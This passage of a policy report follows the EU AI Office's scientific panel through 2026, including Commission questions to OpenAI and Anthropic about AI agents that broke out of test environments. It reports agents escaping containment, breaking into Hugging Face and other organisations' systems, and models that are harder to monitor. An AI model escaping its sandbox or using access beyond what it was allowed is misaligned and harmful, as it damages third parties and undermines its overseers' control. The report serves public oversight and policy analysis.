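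This gives members a reason to spend their time on questions the Office has already asked. Some will still investigate on their own initiative, especially professors who can count the work as research, but members at small non-profits may find that harder to afford. The Commission could remove this bias by paying the rapporteur and contributors for every alert that wins a majority, whether or not the Office acts on it. Members would still not be paid for investigations that found nothing, but the 31-vote rule would protect the budget from frivolous claims.

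## What has the scientific panel done so far?

By early December 2026, six months after the Commission appointed it, the scientific panel had held two regular meetings and one special meeting. It had also contributed to the questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI models that broke out of their test environments. The Commission had not announced any written opinion from the panel or any qualified alert, which is the panel's formal warning about a model. The Commission prompted almost everything the panel is known to have done.

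### The summer and the special meeting

The European Commission counts the meeting of 23 November as the panel's second regular one and the first in person. The first regular meeting therefore took place online, after the appointments on 1 June, and little information about it is public. The Advisory Forum had a more visible start. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which has a permanent seat on the Forum, announced that the Forum would first meet on 19 June, less than three weeks after the appointments (FRA, 2026).

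That summer, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

Cakirtekin's (2026) *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* reports that Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle on 25 August that the EU considered losing control of AI one of the most serious security risks. She later called the panel together. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she told members on 9 October about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. AI agents had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

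The panel discussed the incidents, monitorability and recursive self-improvement that day. Monitorability means whether people can still follow what a model is doing and why. Many safeguards depend on this, because a company that can't follow its model's reasoning may not notice that the model is about to leave its test environment. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building better AI systems. The European Commission lists these subjects on its page about the panel but gives no conclusions.

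The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already published a brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said that stopping the agents was no assurance that people can reliably control more capable ones. The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find that uncertainty reassuring either. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of the EU panel.

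The comparison is a little unfair, because the UN panel writes for governments and the public, while the EU panel advises a regulator that may investigate and fine these companies. The EU panel's members have also promised confidentiality. But they could write about loss of control in general without using any company's documents, and the secretariat would have to publish the result if the panel adopted it as an opinion.

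### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, well before the special meeting. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included Chinese companies. Companies with top-tier models also have copyright duties, so some may have received both sets of questions, which would bring the total below 30.

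Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the safety questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. One security question was whether companies test models in environments the models can't break out of. The Office also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. Virkkunen told TVN24 that evaluation was becoming harder as models advanced and needed a high level of expertise and enough time.

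It is unclear whether the panel had any part in this first round of requests. Virkkunen told the panel on 9 October that the Office had already sent them, and the Commission credits the panel only with questions it contributed after that meeting. Punto Informatico writes that the Office sent the requests on the experts' advice, but the dates don't support this. Members could have given informal advice during the summer, but the Commission has not claimed that they did.

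The second round went to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent the two companies specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, which was 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The panel's questions very probably went into this round, because the Commission's summary of what it asked the companies matches the one its spokesperson gave in November. The companies had to tell the Office:

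- about every case in which a model had breached containment
- whether any of these cases had affected the EU
- what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices

Press reports make the sequence less clear. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the Commission demanded that both companies answer by 12 October. Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that both had voluntarily handed over documents that the Office found insufficient. These reports may describe the August requests or another contact in between. Virkkunen's account is the most direct evidence for the date of the questions about the incidents.

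She gave two reasons for asking again. The companies must report serious incidents to the Office, and she said they had done so, but the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A list of every breach would help with the first problem, but it would leave out any breaches the companies had missed.

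One question is more directly linked to the panel. According to a news report summarised by Uuk, the Commission also asked about claims that the newest models are technically harder to monitor, a subject the panel had discussed four weeks earlier. The timing is consistent with the panel's advice having had an effect, but the Commission had chosen the subjects of the special meeting and may have planned to ask anyway.

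| Date in 2026 | Commission and AI Office | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal requests for information, on safety and on copyright | No announced part |
| 9 October | Virkkunen opens the special meeting | Discusses loss of control, monitorability and self-improving AI |
| 6 November | Questions about incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic | Has contributed questions |
| 16 and 18 November | Meetings of the Advisory Forum and the AI Board | Chair presents the panel at both |
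| 23 November | The Office reports on enforcement and its priorities | Discusses the scope of its first work in five areas |
| Early December | Assesses the companies' replies | No announced part |

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the companies were still testing the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) focuses on this doubt. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

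That reading is a stretch, since a company does not obviously place a model on the market by losing control of it. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* gave what may be a better argument, that the breaches could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An earlier analysis by a writer named Farrell, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, supports this. It argues that providers' duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including pre-training (the first large phase of training), if the company plans to release the model in the EU.

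The dispute also matters to the panel, because if the Act did not apply to models in testing, the Office could do little in response to a panel alert about one, however good the evidence.

### The November meeting

The panel met in Brussels on 23 November, with some members online. In the morning, the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and on the priorities for which it needs scientific advice. It also invited members to suggest topics for the panel's future work, for discussion with the Office.

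In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of their first work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. All but evaluations correspond to the Code's four named risks, with "socio-technical risks" added to harmful manipulation. The term usually refers to harm that arises from the way people and institutions use a technology, so it could give members who work on discrimination a way to bring that topic back in. The panel could also end up doing little work on socio-technical risks.

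The list does not include copyright, although about two-thirds of the requests that Virkkunen described in October concerned copyright and training data. The omission is unsurprising because the Commission did not recruit for copyright expertise, but it means that the Office handles a large part of its enforcement without the panel.

After almost six months, the panel was still working out what to do in each area. This was slow but understandable, since the panel had 60 members and a small secretariat, and the Office was busy with its first cases.

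### Has the panel issued an alert?

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The Commission mentioned none in its account of the November meeting, and none appears on its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November. This is weak evidence, because the rules don't clearly require anyone to publish an alert. But the companies' breaches were already public and the Office was already asking about them, so it would have learned little from an alert about those cases.

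Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that Commission officials planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models between August 2025, when providers' duties began, and August 2026, when the Commission gained its full powers. The plan came to nothing because the panel did not exist for the first ten months of that period and probably could not have sent a formal alert in the last two. The Future of Life Institute dates this power to 2 August 2026.

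Like alerts, written advice from the panel is scarce. In July, artificialintelligenceact.eu described the panel as working transparently and sharing its opinions and recommendations with the public. The Commission has published members' biographies, declarations of interests and the text of the pledges they signed, but no opinions or recommendations appear alongside them. Suggested questions for a request probably don't count as an opinion, and the Office would not want companies to read them in advance.

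The panel's rules of procedure, which set out how members vote on an alert, are not there either. The Commission announced in November that the Advisory Forum had adopted its rules and that the Board had endorsed new ones, but made no such announcement about the panel. The panel may have adopted rules without publishing them. If it has not adopted any, it would have to agree on a voting procedure for its first alert while the risk was already pressing.

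### The AI Board and the Advisory Forum

The three advisory bodies met within eight days of each other in November. On 16 November, the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, presented the panel to the Forum. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh did the same at the Board with Laura Lázaro Cabrera, one of the Forum's two new co-chairs. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) says the participants explored "synergies" between the bodies, but announces no joint project or procedure.

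The panel's work could overlap with the Forum's. According to the European Commission, the AI Office asked Forum members to discuss one of two possible subjects for their advice, AI companions or AI agents. Agents also caused the incidents that the panel is studying. It would make sense for the panel to judge whether a company's containment works, and for the Forum to advise on what hospitals, unions or small firms need when agents enter their systems.

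The panel and the Forum may need each other most on fundamental rights. Lázaro Cabrera works for the European branch of CDT, the group that objected in 2025 when the Code's drafters made assessing discrimination optional, and the EU's rights agency has a permanent seat on the Forum. The panel can send alerts, and many of the people who would notice a rights problem sit on the Forum. The two bodies have no formal channel for passing on such a concern, but the panel's rules don't stop its members from listening to Forum members or inviting them to a hearing.

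### Advice on request or on its own initiative?

The panel has so far worked almost entirely on request. Virkkunen called the special meeting, the Office presented its priorities in November, and the Office sent the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in its own name. The Office decided which of the members' questions to use, but the Commission does not say whether officials asked for them or members offered them.

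Members needed only four weeks after the special meeting to get questions to the companies by suggesting them to the Office. The panel's own procedure for requesting documents has more steps, and the Office can refuse the request at the end. But that procedure gives a rapporteur access to the documents, while members who suggest questions depend on the Office to show them the answers. The Commission has not said whether they will see the replies.

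Virkkunen told ECO that there had been incidents involving companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, but only those two received the November questions. The other companies give the panel its clearest opportunity to act on its own initiative. If members think one of them runs a similar risk, they can warn the Office about its model without waiting for the Office to show interest. They may also have raised this privately.

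Individual members have been bolder than the panel. On 13 October, four days after the special meeting, Bengio and around 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents that should eventually become public. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026), which relays a Reuters story, adds that Virkkunen had told Reuters on the day of the special meeting that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the scientists wanted global rules, but a member of the panel evidently thinks existing oversight falls well short.

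### What outsiders expect

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked for full enforcement of the Act and the Code in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their computing power use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

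Moës runs The Future Society, so companies could cite the letter to question his impartiality, although he serves on the panel in a personal capacity.

The panel is best equipped to meet the demand for independent checking. Zenner hoped in 2025 for members with a record of "scrutinizing industry claims", and the Commission recruited people who know how to measure training compute and test models. So far, the Office has asked the companies questions and is reading their answers. Panel members could help it spot gaps in the answers, but only tests of the models would show whether they are right.

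Such tests may become more likely if the Commission opens formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open them against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Headlines since October about an EU investigation were therefore premature. If the Commission orders an evaluation, it can hire panel members to carry it out.
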